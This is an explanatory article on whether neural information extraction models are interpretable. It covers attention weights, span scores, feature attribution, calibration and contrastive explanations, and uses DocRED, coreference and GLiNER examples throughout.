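# Are information extraction models interpretable? Attention, span scores and tests of faithfulness

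## What extraction models produce and what "interpretable" means

Information extraction is the branch of language processing that turns text into structured records, such as who works for which company, which drug caused which side effect, or where a building stands. Hospitals, banks and search companies use it to fill databases too large to fill by hand. An extractor is a model that produces such records from text.

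An incorrect record in a database looks like a correct one, so users have good reason to ask why the extractor produced it. That question is hard to answer when the extractor is a neural network. Some designers say their extractors are interpretable because a person can inspect the numbers the model computes on the way to its output, such as scores for candidate phrases or the weight each sentence receives in a sum. How well this answers the question depends on what "interpretable" means, and the word covers at least three separate claims.

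### One passage and its records

*DocRED* (Yao, Ye and colleagues, 2019) gives a five-sentence example from Wikipedia about a Swedish orchestra. Sentence 1 introduces Kungliga Hovkapellet, in English the Royal Court Orchestra, and mentions that Stockholm is the capital of Sweden. Sentences 2 and 3 are about the orchestra's singers and players. According to sentence 4, public concerts took place at Riddarhuset in Stockholm from 1731. Sentence 5 adds that the orchestra has belonged to the Royal Swedish Opera since Gustav III founded the opera in 1773.

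Entity recognition finds the names in this text and assigns each a type: Gustav III is a person, Stockholm a location, 1773 a time. Coreference resolution groups the expressions that refer to one thing, so that "Kungliga Hovkapellet", "Royal Court Orchestra" and plain "the orchestra" end up as a single entity. Relation extraction returns facts that connect two entities. The annotators recorded 19 of these for the passage, among them:

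| Subject | Relation | Object | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kungliga Hovkapellet (Royal Court Orchestra) | part of | Royal Swedish Opera | sentence 5 |
| Riddarhuset | country | Sweden | sentences 1 and 4 |

Slot filling extracts the same facts, but the user first names an entity and a fixed list of fields (country, founder, parent organization), and the extractor fills in those the text supports. *Position-aware Self-attention with Relative Positional Encodings for Slot Filling* (Bilan and Roth, 2018) treats the task as relation extraction between a "query" entity and a candidate "object", so findings about relation extractors usually apply to slot filling too.

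The last column of the table lists the evidence, which is the sentences that someone offers as the reason for an item. Riddarhuset has two because no single sentence places the building in Sweden. A reader has to combine the mention of the concert hall in Stockholm with the remark about the capital.

The full DocRED dataset covers the introductory sections of 5,053 Wikipedia articles and holds 56,354 relational facts. These fall into 96 types taken from Wikidata, the database that accompanies Wikipedia. Software proposed about 28 relations per document. Annotators, working from the document alone, then removed the wrong ones, added any missing ones they noticed, and marked every sentence that supported each relation they kept. More than one sentence supported 46.4 percent of the relation instances, and Yao and colleagues report that a reader needs several sentences to get 40.7 percent of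 the facts.

Researchers who study explanations keep using DocRED because those sentence marks let them compare the sentences a model ranks highly with the ones a person would cite. But the marks record human judgment about the text, and an extractor may have reached the same triple in a different way.

### Scoring spans, and pooling with attention

Many extractors score spans. A span is a run of consecutive words that the model treats as one candidate item. A text of T words contains T(T+1)/2 spans, so a ten-word sentence has 55. The coreference model in *End-to-end Neural Coreference Resolution* (Lee, He and colleagues, 2017) turns each span of up to ten words into a vector and uses the vector to score whether the span mentions an entity. It then discards most of the spans. In a document of 454 words, the average length in the training data, the ten-word limit leaves about 4,500 spans,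 and the model keeps at most 181 of these.

The model then scores each pair of remaining spans on how well the earlier span fits as the thing the later one refers back to, and adds this score to the two spans' mention scores. It links each span to the earlier span with the highest total, or to none if every total is negative, and the links together define the groups. Turning scores into a consistent final output in this way is called decoding. Lee and colleagues called the model "relatively interpretable" because of these scores and an attention mechanism inside the spans.

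Attention pooling solves a different problem, that of making one decision from many pieces of text when some of them are useless. The problem was acute in *Neural Relation Extraction with Selective Attention over Instances* (Lin, Shen and colleagues, 2016), because the training labels came from distant supervision. If a database lists Bill Gates as the founder of Microsoft, distant supervision labels every sentence containing both names as a statement of that fact. One of the paper's examples contains both names but links Gates's turn to philanthropy with Microsoft's antitrust troubles, with no mention of who founded the company.

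Their model gathers all the sentences that mention a pair of entities and turns each sentence i into a vector xᵢ. Three steps follow.

eᵢ = xᵢ A r

αᵢ = exp(eᵢ) / Σₖ exp(eₖ)

s = Σᵢ αᵢ xᵢ

In the first line, r is a learned vector for the relation and A is a learned diagonal matrix, so eᵢ is a score for how well sentence i matches the relation. The second line, the softmax, turns the scores into attention weights αᵢ, which are positive and add up to one. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The third line uses these weights to combine the sentence vectors into a single vector s, and a final layer computes Ms + d, which holds one score for every relation type. Other extractors apply the same method to words instead of sentences, as Lee and colleagues do inside each span. A biomedical extractor in *Sentence Bag Graph Formulation for Biomedical Distant Supervision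 Relation Extraction* (2023) still uses these equations almost unchanged.

Lin and colleagues tested the weights on New York Times articles against two alternatives, a plain average of the sentences and a rule that keeps only the most likely one. Attention gave the highest precision (the share of returned facts that are correct) across the whole range of recall (the share of known facts found), so the weights improve extraction. *A Survey of Deep Learning Methods for Relation Extraction* (2017) goes further and treats the weights as also identifying the sentences that mattered, remarking that the model can "inherently identify the important sentences from the noisy ones".

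The algebra gives some reason for caution even before any experiment. Because the final layer is linear, the relation scores are

Ms + d = Σᵢ αᵢ (M xᵢ) + d

and what sentence i adds to a relation's score is its attention weight *times* whatever M makes of its vector. A sentence with weight 0.67 can add almost nothing, if M maps its vector close to zero for that relation, while a sentence with weight 0.09 tips the result. Someone who reads only the weights has read one factor of a product. And this is the favorable case, where one linear layer separates the weights from the output. In the coreference model a further neural network sits in between, and the product does not come apart so neatly.

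### Three claims in one word

*Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) reviewed more than 110 explanation methods and found no established technical definition of interpretability, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still describes the concept as ill-defined. For extraction models, most of the confusion goes away if one asks which of three things a designer is claiming.

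One claim is that the computation splits into parts a person can read. Zachary Lipton, in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), called this decomposability and distinguished it from simulatability, which concerns the model as a whole, and from the transparency of the training algorithm. Both designs above are partly decomposable. The coreference total is a sum of a few named scores, and the pooled relation score is a sum with one term per sentence. But these parts are readable only to a certain depth, because each mention score comes from a network with two hidden layers and each sentence vector mixes all the words in the sentence. The parts are also not fully separate, since under a softmax, raising one sentence's score lowers the weights of all the others.

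The other two claims concern explanations. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes them in a way that most later work follows. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, while faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's prediction.

Suppose that an extractor returns Sweden for the Riddarhuset record only because the building's name looks Swedish. It would be using a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the data without expressing the fact. An explanation that highlights sentences 1 and 4 would be plausible, since it would satisfy readers and match DocRED's annotators exactly, but it would not be faithful, because it would misstate why the model answered Sweden. An explanation that highlights the letters "-huset" would be faithful but implausible, and most readers would take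 it for a bug.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94 percent accuracy on held-out posts. The paper's explanation method put the weight on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. The training data suggested that this explanation was correct, because "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the examples, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism class. Anyone who rejected the explanation because it looked absurd would have missed the problem and trusted the classifier.

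In the 2022 preprint of their survey, Lyu and colleagues illustrate the split with two extreme examples. A printout of all the model's weights would be a perfectly faithful explanation that convinces no one. If one instead asked the audience which words they would have relied on and presented those words as the model's explanation, it would convince everyone but have nothing to do with how the model works. They also point out that an odd-looking explanation is hard to use because a user cannot tell from the oddness alone whether the model's reasoning is odd or the explanation misdescribes it.

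An explanation can help users without reflecting how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a system that highlights random content words when the model's output is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better with the highlights, since they would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, but none of the highlighted words would have played any special part in the prediction. For the same reason, Jacovi and Goldberg want human ratings and human-labeled evidence kept out of tests of faithfulness altogether. This strict rule disqualifies DocRED's marked evidence sentences as a test of what a model used.

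They argue that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable", and so needs no external explanation, has to be verified with the same tests that apply to explanations added after the fact. Their example was attention, which some researchers had taken to be inherently interpretable before later experiments cast doubt on its faithfulness.

Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing tests of faithfulness rest on three assumptions, which they report without endorsing. The first is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. The second is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs only if its reasoning is similar. The third is that some parts of the input matter more than others, and that each part contributes independently. Every heat map over words relies on the third assumption, which is doubtful for relation extraction. In the orchestra passage,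 sentence 4 supports "country: Sweden" only when combined with sentence 1, and by the DocRED figures a large minority of facts also need more than one sentence.

Because these assumptions are shaky, almost any explanation method will fail on some input, and Jacovi and Goldberg thought that more counterexamples proving unfaithfulness would not advance the field. They wanted researchers to measure how faithful a method is for a given model, task and kind of input. Four years later, Lyu and colleagues found that there was still no accepted standard for measuring faithfulness. In *Towards Transparent AI*, Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that language models have made the problem more serious, because their size and architecture make it easier for a convincing explanation to miss what drove the output.

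### Methods that assign credit to words

A model computes attention weights as it makes a prediction, whereas feature attribution methods compute a number for each input word in a separate step. Researchers use these methods to explain predictions and as a comparison for attention. Let F be the score an extractor gives an item, such as the probability of a relation. Words enter the model as vectors, so F has a derivative, or gradient, with respect to each word's vector.

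Gradient saliency is the size of that gradient, which measures how strongly a small change in the word's vector would move the score. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used the idea to map which parts of an image support a class. Gradient times input multiplies the gradient by the word's vector and adds up the products. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes this as a first-order estimate of how the score would change if the input were zero.

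Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced, follows the gradient along a straight line from a neutral baseline x′ (for text, a vector of zeros) to the real input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + t(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dt

The attributions then add up exactly to F(x) − F(x′), a property that its inventors call completeness.

Leave-one-out measures a word's importance without derivatives, by erasing the word, running the model again and recording how far the score falls. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, did this with the log-likelihood of the correct label and found that some words had negative importance, meaning that removing them improved the prediction. LIME, the method Ribeiro and colleagues used in the newsgroup case, erases many random subsets of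 words, runs the model on each altered copy, and fits a small linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the attributions. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that if the original model is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation.

These methods can give different results even for a simple function. Sundararajan and colleagues use one that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 for larger x. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so gradient saliency and gradient times input both give x no credit. Integrated gradients, with a baseline of zero, gives x a credit of 1, and so does erasure.

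Another of their examples is closer to the Riddarhuset problem. The function min(x₁, x₂) is a crude model of a fact that needs two sentences, since it stays at zero if either input is missing. With x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a baseline of zero, three methods divide the credit differently, though each calculation is correct. Integrated gradients assigns all the credit to x₁. A cost-sharing method from economics, which averages over the orders in which the inputs could be introduced, gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that a preference between these two is "somewhat subjective". Leave-one-out gives each input the full amount, for a total of twice the output.

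Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions, for example about what counts as an absent word or which baseline is neutral. They cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. So if an attention weight and a gradient give different estimates of a word's importance, that difference alone doesn't show that the attention weight is wrong.

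## What span scores reveal about a decision

Lee and colleagues called their coreference model relatively interpretable. For example, they argued that when it misses a link, the scores "directly indicate" whether the model rated one of the spans poorly as a mention or the pair poorly as a match. It is easy to follow how the scores add up for each link, but less clear that they identify a cause of the model's decision.

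### A missed link, term by term

Let span i be the later of two spans and span j the earlier one. With s_m for the mention scores and s_a for the pair score, the total for the link is

s(i, j) = s_m(i) + s_m(j) + s_a(i, j)

and the option of making no link always scores 0. A softmax over all the options for span i turns these totals into probabilities. Because the no-link option sits at 0, s(i, j) is the logarithm of a ratio, the probability of linking i to j divided by the probability of no link.

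Suppose that in the orchestra passage the model fails to link "the orchestra" to "Kungliga Hovkapellet". Using invented numbers, say the Swedish name has a mention score of 1.2, "the orchestra" has a mention score of −2.0, and the pair score is 0.5. The total is 1.2 − 2.0 + 0.5 = −0.3, which makes the link 0.74 times as likely as no link, so the model leaves "the orchestra" unlinked. The mention score for "the orchestra" is the only negative term, so it looks like the cause, and someone debugging the model would work on mention detection.

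The trouble is that the same total splits into three parts in many other ways. Take any function f that assigns a number to each span, add it to the mention scores, and subtract it from the pair scores:

[s_m(i) + f(i)] + [s_m(j) + f(j)] + [s_a(i, j) − f(i) − f(j)] = s(i, j)

Every total stays the same, and so does every probability the model derives from them. If f is 2.5 for "the orchestra" and 0 for "Kungliga Hovkapellet", the mention score of "the orchestra" becomes 0.5, which looks acceptable. The pair score drops to −2.0, so the same missed link now looks like a failure to match the two spans.

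| Term | Original split | f = 2.5 for the second span only | f = 2.5 for every span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention score, "Kungliga Hovkapellet" | 1.2 | 1.2 | 3.7 |
| Mention score, "the orchestra" | −2.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Pair score | 0.5 | −2.0 | −4.5 |
| Total | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

The architecture allows this because the pair network receives both span vectors as input and, if it is large enough, can subtract whatever the mention network adds. Lee and colleagues noticed a related problem and fixed the no-link score at 0 partly to remove what they call a "spurious degree of freedom". If that score could vary, adding the same amount to it and to every link total would leave all the probabilities unchanged. Fixing it gives the totals a definite meaning, but doesn't determine how each total is divided between the mention and pair scores.

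A decent reply is that the model also uses the mention scores to prune its candidates before it compares any pairs. If a function f shuffled the order of these scores, the model would discard real mentions and keep junk, and its accuracy would suffer. Training also works against such shuffling, because it pushes up the scores only of spans from the annotated coreference groups. The resulting order is sensible. When the model keeps 0.4 spans per word of text, it retains 92.7 percent of the annotated mentions, and between 75 and 90 percent of the retained spans of two to five words are complete grammatical phrases.

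So the freedom to adjust the scores is smaller in practice than in theory. But pruning depends only on the *order* of the mention scores, and the last column of the table preserves that order because it raises every span by the same 2.5. Stretching or squeezing all the mention scores, with matching changes to the pair scores, also preserves it. We can therefore say that the model ranks "the orchestra" below "Kungliga Hovkapellet" as a mention. But the position of zero on that scale is arbitrary, so the mention score being the negative term doesn't show that it caused the miss.

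Statisticians know this problem from additive models, which predict an outcome by summing separate effects of single variables and of pairs. In *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019) write one function of two yes-or-no variables in four ways. The interaction looks like AND in one version and like OR in another, although all four give identical outputs. They move as much as possible into the single-variable effects by requiring each pair effect to average zero over either variable. This makes the split unique only for a given distribution of the data, which sets the weights for the averages. For coreference, the split would depend on which partners one chose to average over, such as all spans or only plausible mentions.

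### Replacing a component instead of reading its score

The factors did help Lee and colleagues find a weakness, but in a different way. Because mention detection is a separate step, they could replace it. When they gave the model exactly the mentions that appear in the annotated groups, in both training and testing, F1 (which combines precision and recall) rose from 67.7 to 85.2 on the development data. With mentions from an older rule-based detector, F1 was 66.7. These results are much better evidence of where the errors come from than a negative term in a sum, because they measure the effect of changing the component.

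It still needs care, because the annotators of this dataset marked only expressions that corefer with something, so a list of gold mentions also shows which spans corefer. Wu and Gardner (2020), in *Understanding Mention Detector-Linker Interaction in Neural Coreference Resolution*, separated the benefit of knowing which spans are mentions from the benefit of knowing which ones corefer, using a successor model that divides the task in the same way. Their baseline had an F1 of 78.3. Retraining with a perfect list of coreferring mentions raised it to 92.4, but when the list also contained mentions that corefer with nothing, F1 reached only 80.1. Wu and Gardner had to generate those extra mentions with heuristics. On PreCo, whose annotators did mark them, F1 rose from 84.6 to 96.5 with only the coreferring mentions and to 89.1 with all mentions.

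Most of the benefit of "perfect mentions", then, came from knowing which mentions corefer with another mention. A mention score is a poor guide to that, because the network computes it from one span at a time. Wu and Gardner trained two classifiers with the detector's structure on PreCo. The one that identified all mentions reached an F1 of 79.9, while the one that identified only coreferring mentions reached 54.3. When the same string occurred in a document both with and without a coreferring mention, the second classifier performed almost exactly at chance.

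They also ran the opposite replacement, keeping the model's own imperfect mention candidates and supplying perfect linking decisions. F1 rose to 97.1. An engineer could therefore attribute most of the model's errors to the mention detector based on the first experiment, or to the linker based on the second. Both experiments are sound, but the two components' work overlaps, so a perfect version of either one corrects most of the errors.

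### Attention inside the span

The claim to interpretability also rested on the attention weights that the coreference model computes over the words of each span. Lee and colleagues wanted a learned substitute for the grammatical head of a phrase, the word that the others modify, which earlier systems had obtained from a parser. For retained spans that match a phrase in the annotated syntax, they checked whether the word with the highest weight was the head. It was in 68 to 93 percent of cases, depending on the length of the span, although the model was trained without head labels.

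Lee and colleagues give appealing examples. In "A fire in a Bangladeshi garment factory", most of the weight falls on "fire", and the model correctly links the phrase to "the blaze". In the shorter span "a Bangladeshi garment factory", most of it falls on "factory", and the model links the phrase to "the four-story building". The model also wrongly links "The flight attendants" to "The pilots'", with weight on "attendants" and "pilots". They attribute this error to the two words having similar vectors, which is a plausible explanation that an engineer could follow up.

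Agreement with grammar is evidence that the attention weights are plausible, but the architecture gives reasons to doubt that they show everything the score depends on. The model represents a span by concatenating a vector for its first word, a vector for its last word, the attention-weighted sum of its words, and a code for its length. The two boundary vectors come from a recurrent network that reads the whole sentence in both directions, so they can carry information about any word in the sentence, whatever its attention weight. If "fire" had a weight of zero, the scoring networks could still receive information about it through the vector for "A".

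Removing the attention mechanism lowered F1 by 1.3 points, while removing the distance and width features lowered it by 3.8. So attention contributes something, but a model without it gets most of the same answers. Attention weights also can't explain why the model chose one antecedent over another, because the weights for a span depend only on that span and its sentence, and are the same whichever earlier span the model compares it with. The head-agreement figures don't show whether changing attention weights changes an extractor's output, but researchers have tested this directly.

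### Matching spans to type names

Entity recognizers of the GLiNER family have a simpler score. Zaratiana, Tomeh and colleagues (2023), in *GLiNER*, wanted a small model that could find any type of entity a user cares to name, such as "concert hall", without retraining. The user's type names and the text go into one transformer, a network that uses attention to mix information among all the words it receives. It produces a vector for each type and each word. A small network then combines the vectors for a span's first and last words into a span vector S, and a further network refines the type vector into q. The score for a span from word i to word j and a type t is

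φ(i, j, t) = σ(Sᵢⱼ · qₜ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The dot product measures how well the two vectors match, and σ converts it to a score between 0 and 1. A dot product of 0 gives 0.5 and a dot product of 2 gives 0.88. The decoder considers only spans that score above 0.5 and accepts them from the highest score down, so it can reject a high-scoring span because an overlapping one scored higher.

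A reader gets one score per span and type, which is useful for sorting spans. Breaking the score down reveals less than breaking down the coreference total, because the score is a dot product, a sum of several hundred products, and none of the dimensions has a name. The individual products are also no more unique than the terms of the coreference sum, since rotating the span and type vectors together would change them all and leave the score unchanged. The type names share a transformer with the text, so adding "organization" to the request can change a span's score for "location".

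Stepanov and Shtopko (2024), in *GLiNER Multi-Task*, built a variant whose score does split by word. Their model gives each word k an "inside" score for a type, and the span score is the plain average:

φ(i, j, t) = (1 / (j − i + 1)) Σₖ φ_inside(k, t), for k from i to j

If the words of "Royal Swedish Opera" had inside scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9 for "organization", the span would score their average, 0.8, and a reader could see that the score for "Swedish" lowered it. This makes only the last step of the decision easier to read. The network has already mixed in the surrounding words when it outputs the 0.6, so that score doesn't measure what the word "Swedish" contributed. The model also predicts where entities start and end, and those predictions aren't part of the average.

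*The Million-Label NER* (Stepanov, Shtopko and colleagues, 2026) introduced the GLiNER bi-encoder, in which one transformer encodes the text, a separate one encodes the type names, and their outputs are combined only in the final dot product. The design was meant to increase speed. An application can compute the type vectors once and reuse them, which made the model up to 130 times faster with 1,024 types. Unless the designer switches on an optional layer that mixes the two sides, the score for "location" also no longer depends on which other types the user requested. This makes a change in the score easier to interpret, because the other requested types can be ruled out as a cause.

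*Calibrated Typed Decisions for Entity, Relation, and Event Extraction* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presents CALON, an extractor designed so that types and candidate spans influence one another before scoring. For each span, the probabilities of the requested types and a "none of these" option sum to one. A span can get a low probability for "city" simply because "location" was also requested and received some of the probability. CALON therefore uses the total probability across all requested types to decide whether to extract the span, and then chooses its type.

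### Does 0.9 mean nine times out of ten?

A score between 0 and 1 looks like a probability, and Zaratiana and colleagues write that theirs can be interpreted as one. Mejer and Crammer (2011), in *Confidence Estimation in Structured Prediction*, distinguish relative from absolute confidence. A *relative* confidence only supports comparisons, such as whether one item is more likely to be right than another. An *absolute* confidence has to match frequencies, so about 90 percent of all items with a confidence near 0.9 should be correct. Scores that pass this test are calibrated.

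The argument for GLiNER rests on its training loss, binary cross-entropy, which is at its minimum only when the score equals the true probability. A model that minimized it perfectly would therefore be calibrated on data like its training data. The 2026 bi-encoder instead uses focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the model already gets right. In *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation*, Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020) proved that minimizing focal loss does not guarantee calibration, because the ideal scores keep the right order but have the wrong values. In the plain two-class case, with the focusing parameter at 2 as in the bi-encoder, the loss is at its minimum with a score of 0.7 when the true probability is about 0.91. The bi-encoder's loss also weights positive and negative examples differently, which shifts these figures again. Real networks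 are often overconfident for other reasons, so the two errors may partly cancel, and the net error has to be measured.

Span-based recognizers were already known to be overconfident. Zhu and Li (2022), in *Boundary Smoothing for Named Entity Recognition*, traced part of this overconfidence to training labels that treat boundaries as certain. For example, annotators have to decide whether "The" belongs to "The White House", and the usual labels then give the chosen span full credit and the other none. Zhu and Li moved some of the credit to neighboring spans, which improved both calibration and accuracy.

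The best recent measurements for the GLiNER family come from Chaganti (2026), in *On-Device Named-Entity Recognition*, who tested three sizes of the model on newswire, social media posts and long news articles. The scores ranked spans well, with a randomly chosen correct span scoring higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one 76 to 86 percent of the time. They were poor as probabilities. Calibration error, the average gap between the scores and the share of spans that turn out correct, ranged from 0.24 to 0.47, always toward overconfidence. Temperature scaling, which divides the raw scores by a fitted constant before they are converted to the 0-to-1 range, roughly halved the error without changing the order. Chaganti recommends ranking spans by score but not reading the score as a probability.

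CALON shows how a routine training decision can distort a probability. Most candidate spans by far are not entities, so Wang and colleagues gave those spans less weight in training. If the weight is one tenth, the model learns odds against a span being an entity that are ten times too low. When the true odds are 9 to 1 against, the model gives 0.9 to 1, which is a 53 percent probability of being an entity instead of 10 percent. Since the size of the distortion is known, Wang and colleagues could correct it with a constant. After they did this and refitted the temperature and threshold, calibration error fell from 0.33 to 0.23 for entities, from 0.25 to 0.10 for relations and from 0.51 to 0.39 for the participants in events. F1 hardly changed, and the extractor returned much the same items as before with noticeably different probabilities.

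The same score can also mean different things in different models and languages, so 0.4 might indicate a confident yes in one setting and a no in another. *What Matters When Building Universal Multilingual Named Entity Recognition Models?* (Golde, Haller and Akbik, 2026) compared models that read text and type names together with models that read them separately. Correct spans scored 0.573 on average in the first design and 0.384 in the second, and the best cut-off was about 0.4 to 0.5 in the first and 0.2 to 0.3 in the second. The best cut-off also varied by script, ranging from 0.25–0.30 for Chinese and Japanese to 0.45–0.60 for languages in the Latin alphabet.

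Low scores for correct spans are compatible with Chaganti's finding of overconfidence because the two studies average over different spans. Chaganti looked at the spans a model returned, including the wrong ones, while Golde and colleagues looked at the spans annotators had marked, including those a model missed. Which spans a study averages over matters a good deal in this literature. Zhu and Li found that entities make up 0.93 percent of the candidate spans in a standard newswire dataset, so averaging calibration error over *all* candidates would make any model that gives nearly every span a score close to zero look very well calibrated.

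### From a probability to a reason

Even if these problems were fixed, and a relation extractor's answers with a score of 0.9 were correct nine times out of ten, the extractor could still be relying on the "-huset" shortcut. If it gives "Sweden" a score of 0.9 for every building whose name has that ending, and 90 percent of those buildings in the data are in Sweden, it is perfectly calibrated on them. Another extractor might reach the same score by combining the two evidence sentences. Calibration compares scores with outcomes, so no calibration test can show which extractor used the shortcut.

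A high score also does not show that the extractor saw similar names in training. Chaganti found that the smallest GLiNER model's average confidence was higher in documents where it was more accurate, but had no significant correlation with the share of a document's names that were absent from the training data.

The arithmetic is more useful for finding the stage at which an item was lost. In the coreference model, a mention of more than ten words never gets a score, which affects fewer than 2 percent of the mentions in the training data. A shorter mention may be lost because it falls below the pruning cut-off, because its total stays under zero, or because a wrong antecedent scores higher than the right one. In GLiNER, a span may be lost because it misses the threshold or because an overlapping span scores higher. An engineer can check which of these happened for any single error, and the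 answer doesn't depend on how one splits a total into parts. The engineer can also see exactly how far a score fell short. For example, the link from "the orchestra" to "Kungliga Hovkapellet" needed another 0.3.

But the sum doesn't show which words in the passage made that mention score −2.0. To find out, someone has to change the words or the network and run the extractor again.

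## Explaining one item in a structured output

Before erasing words and rerunning an extractor, one has to decide which part of the output to watch. This was easy with the newsgroup classifier because each post got a single label, but an extractor may return 19 facts from five sentences. A user may want to know why a name has the type "place", why it stops a word early, or why a fact is missing from the output. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2017), in *A causal framework for explaining the predictions of black-box sequence-to-sequence models*, pointed out that with structured outputs one must choose which parts of a prediction to explain as well as how to explain them. Attribution methods also need the chosen part expressed as a single number, because they measure what changes that number.

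### A span that passes the threshold and disappears

Suppose a recognizer built like GLiNER processes "Maria left Bank of America in June" and gives "America" a score of 0.75 as a place and "Bank of America" a score of 0.70 as an organization. Both scores pass the threshold of 0.5, but the decoder accepts the higher-scoring "America" first and then rejects "Bank of America" because the two spans overlap. The user gets a place where the text names a bank. The newer bi-encoder from Stepanov and colleagues selects spans in the same way.

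"Bank of America" is missing from the output because an overlapping span scored higher and the decoder allowed only one of them. Its own score of 0.70 was high enough for it to be extracted. Zaratiana and colleagues also gave GLiNER a nested mode, in which the decoder accepts an entity that lies entirely inside another, and in that mode the same scores would produce both spans. Attribution on the score of "Bank of America", such as leave-one-out, would show which words helped the span reach 0.70, but it would leave out the overlapping span and the decoder's rule.

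The margin between the two spans is a better number to explain. It helps to convert the scores to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which puts the threshold at 0. The bank then has 0.85 and the country 1.10. Erasing words outside the spans might have these effects:

| Words erased | "Bank of America" | "America" | Margin for the bank | Decoder returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.85 | 1.10 | −0.25 | "America" |
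| "in June" | 0.45 | 0.70 | −0.25 | "America" |
| "left" | 0.80 | 0.50 | +0.30 | "Bank of America" |

"In June" contributes the most to the bank's own score, 0.40, while "left" contributes only 0.05. But "in June" contributes nothing to the margin, because it raises both spans' scores equally, and "left" contributes −0.55. People leave countries as well as employers, and in this example the verb supports the country much more than the bank. Only the contributions to the margin identify "left" as the word whose removal makes the model select the bank again.

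An explanation of why one output occurred instead of another is called contrastive. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, adapted three attribution methods to this purpose. Their version of leave-one-out, for a target output t, an alternative f (the "foil") and an input word w, is

[q(t) − q(t without w)] − [q(f) − q(f without w)]

where q is the model's score for an output. For "left" this gives (0.85 − 0.80) − (1.10 − 0.50) = −0.55, as above.

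In Yin and Neubig's example, the language model GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Ordinary attribution usually gives the most credit to the last word, "from". That is reasonable, since "from" takes a verb ending in "-ing", but it doesn't explain why the model chose "barking". With "crying" as the foil, the credit goes to "dog", and with "walking" as the foil, it goes to "stop".

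They also tested 12 kinds of grammatical choice in which a grammar rule identifies the deciding word. For example, "teenagers" decides between "themselves" and "herself" after "Many teenagers were helping". Overall, contrastive explanations agreed with these rules better than ordinary explanations did, in both GPT-2 and GPT-Neo. The ordinary explanations did not always beat random scores. Strictly speaking, this tests plausibility rather than faithfulness, though the sentences contain few other clues to the right word.

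Contrast works only if one picks the right competitor, and overlapping spans can form chains. In "a hotel near New York Times Square", suppose that "Times Square" scores 0.8, "New York Times" 0.7 and "New York" 0.6. The decoder accepts "Times Square", which eliminates "New York Times", and then accepts "New York". So "New York" appears in the output even though "New York Times" overlaps it and scored higher. If erasing "hotel" lowered "Times Square" to 0.65, the decoder would return only "New York Times". "New York" would drop out with its own score unchanged, because the score of "Times Square" fell, although the two spans share no words.

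The right contrast depends on the decoder. *Named Entity Recognition as Structured Span Prediction* (Zaratiana, Tomeh and colleagues, 2022) compares greedy selection with an exact algorithm that finds the set of non-overlapping spans with the highest total score. If "New York Times" scored 0.8 and the two places scored 0.7 and 0.6, the greedy decoder would return the newspaper. The exact decoder would return the places, because they total 1.3, even though the newspaper outscores each of them individually. Explaining why the newspaper was left out therefore requires comparing the best set that includes it with the best set that doesn't.

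These cases occur in real data. On a dataset of scientific papers, greedy selection raised precision from 67.8 to 75.1 and lowered recall from 69.9 to 67.8, so the rule against overlaps removed some correct entities along with many wrong ones. Greedy and exact selection had almost the same F1, which suggests that the two rarely disagree in well-trained models.

### Other questions and other numbers

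The same idea covers other questions about an item.

| Question | Number to explain |
|---|---|
| Why is it an organization and not a place? | Score as an organization minus score of the same span as a place |
| Why does it start at "Bank" and not at "The"? | Score of the span minus score of the longer span |
| Why is it missing? | Score minus that of the span that displaced it, or minus the threshold if it fell short |
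| Why did the model write this whole record? | Log-probability of the record, or its lead over another record |

A raw score, or logit, can mislead even on a simple question about an entity's type. If a word raised the logits of all the types equally, it would get credit for raising the "organization" logit, but the probability of "organization" after the softmax would not change.

*Attribution Through the Decoder* (Bin Zaqy and Bent, 2026) studies the same problem in networks that predict directions from images. These networks output a vector, and the decoder keeps its direction and discards its length. When one half of a test image affected only the length, standard attribution still gave that half up to 72 percent of the credit. Differentiating the decoded prediction instead of the raw output fixed this.

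Their solution requires a smooth decoder, and greedy selection isn't smooth. A tiny change to a word's vector usually leaves the selected spans unchanged, but the selection jumps when two scores cross. The gradient of the final output is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps. Erasing whole words and rerunning the decoder still works, but it gives no information about words that don't change the selection when removed individually.

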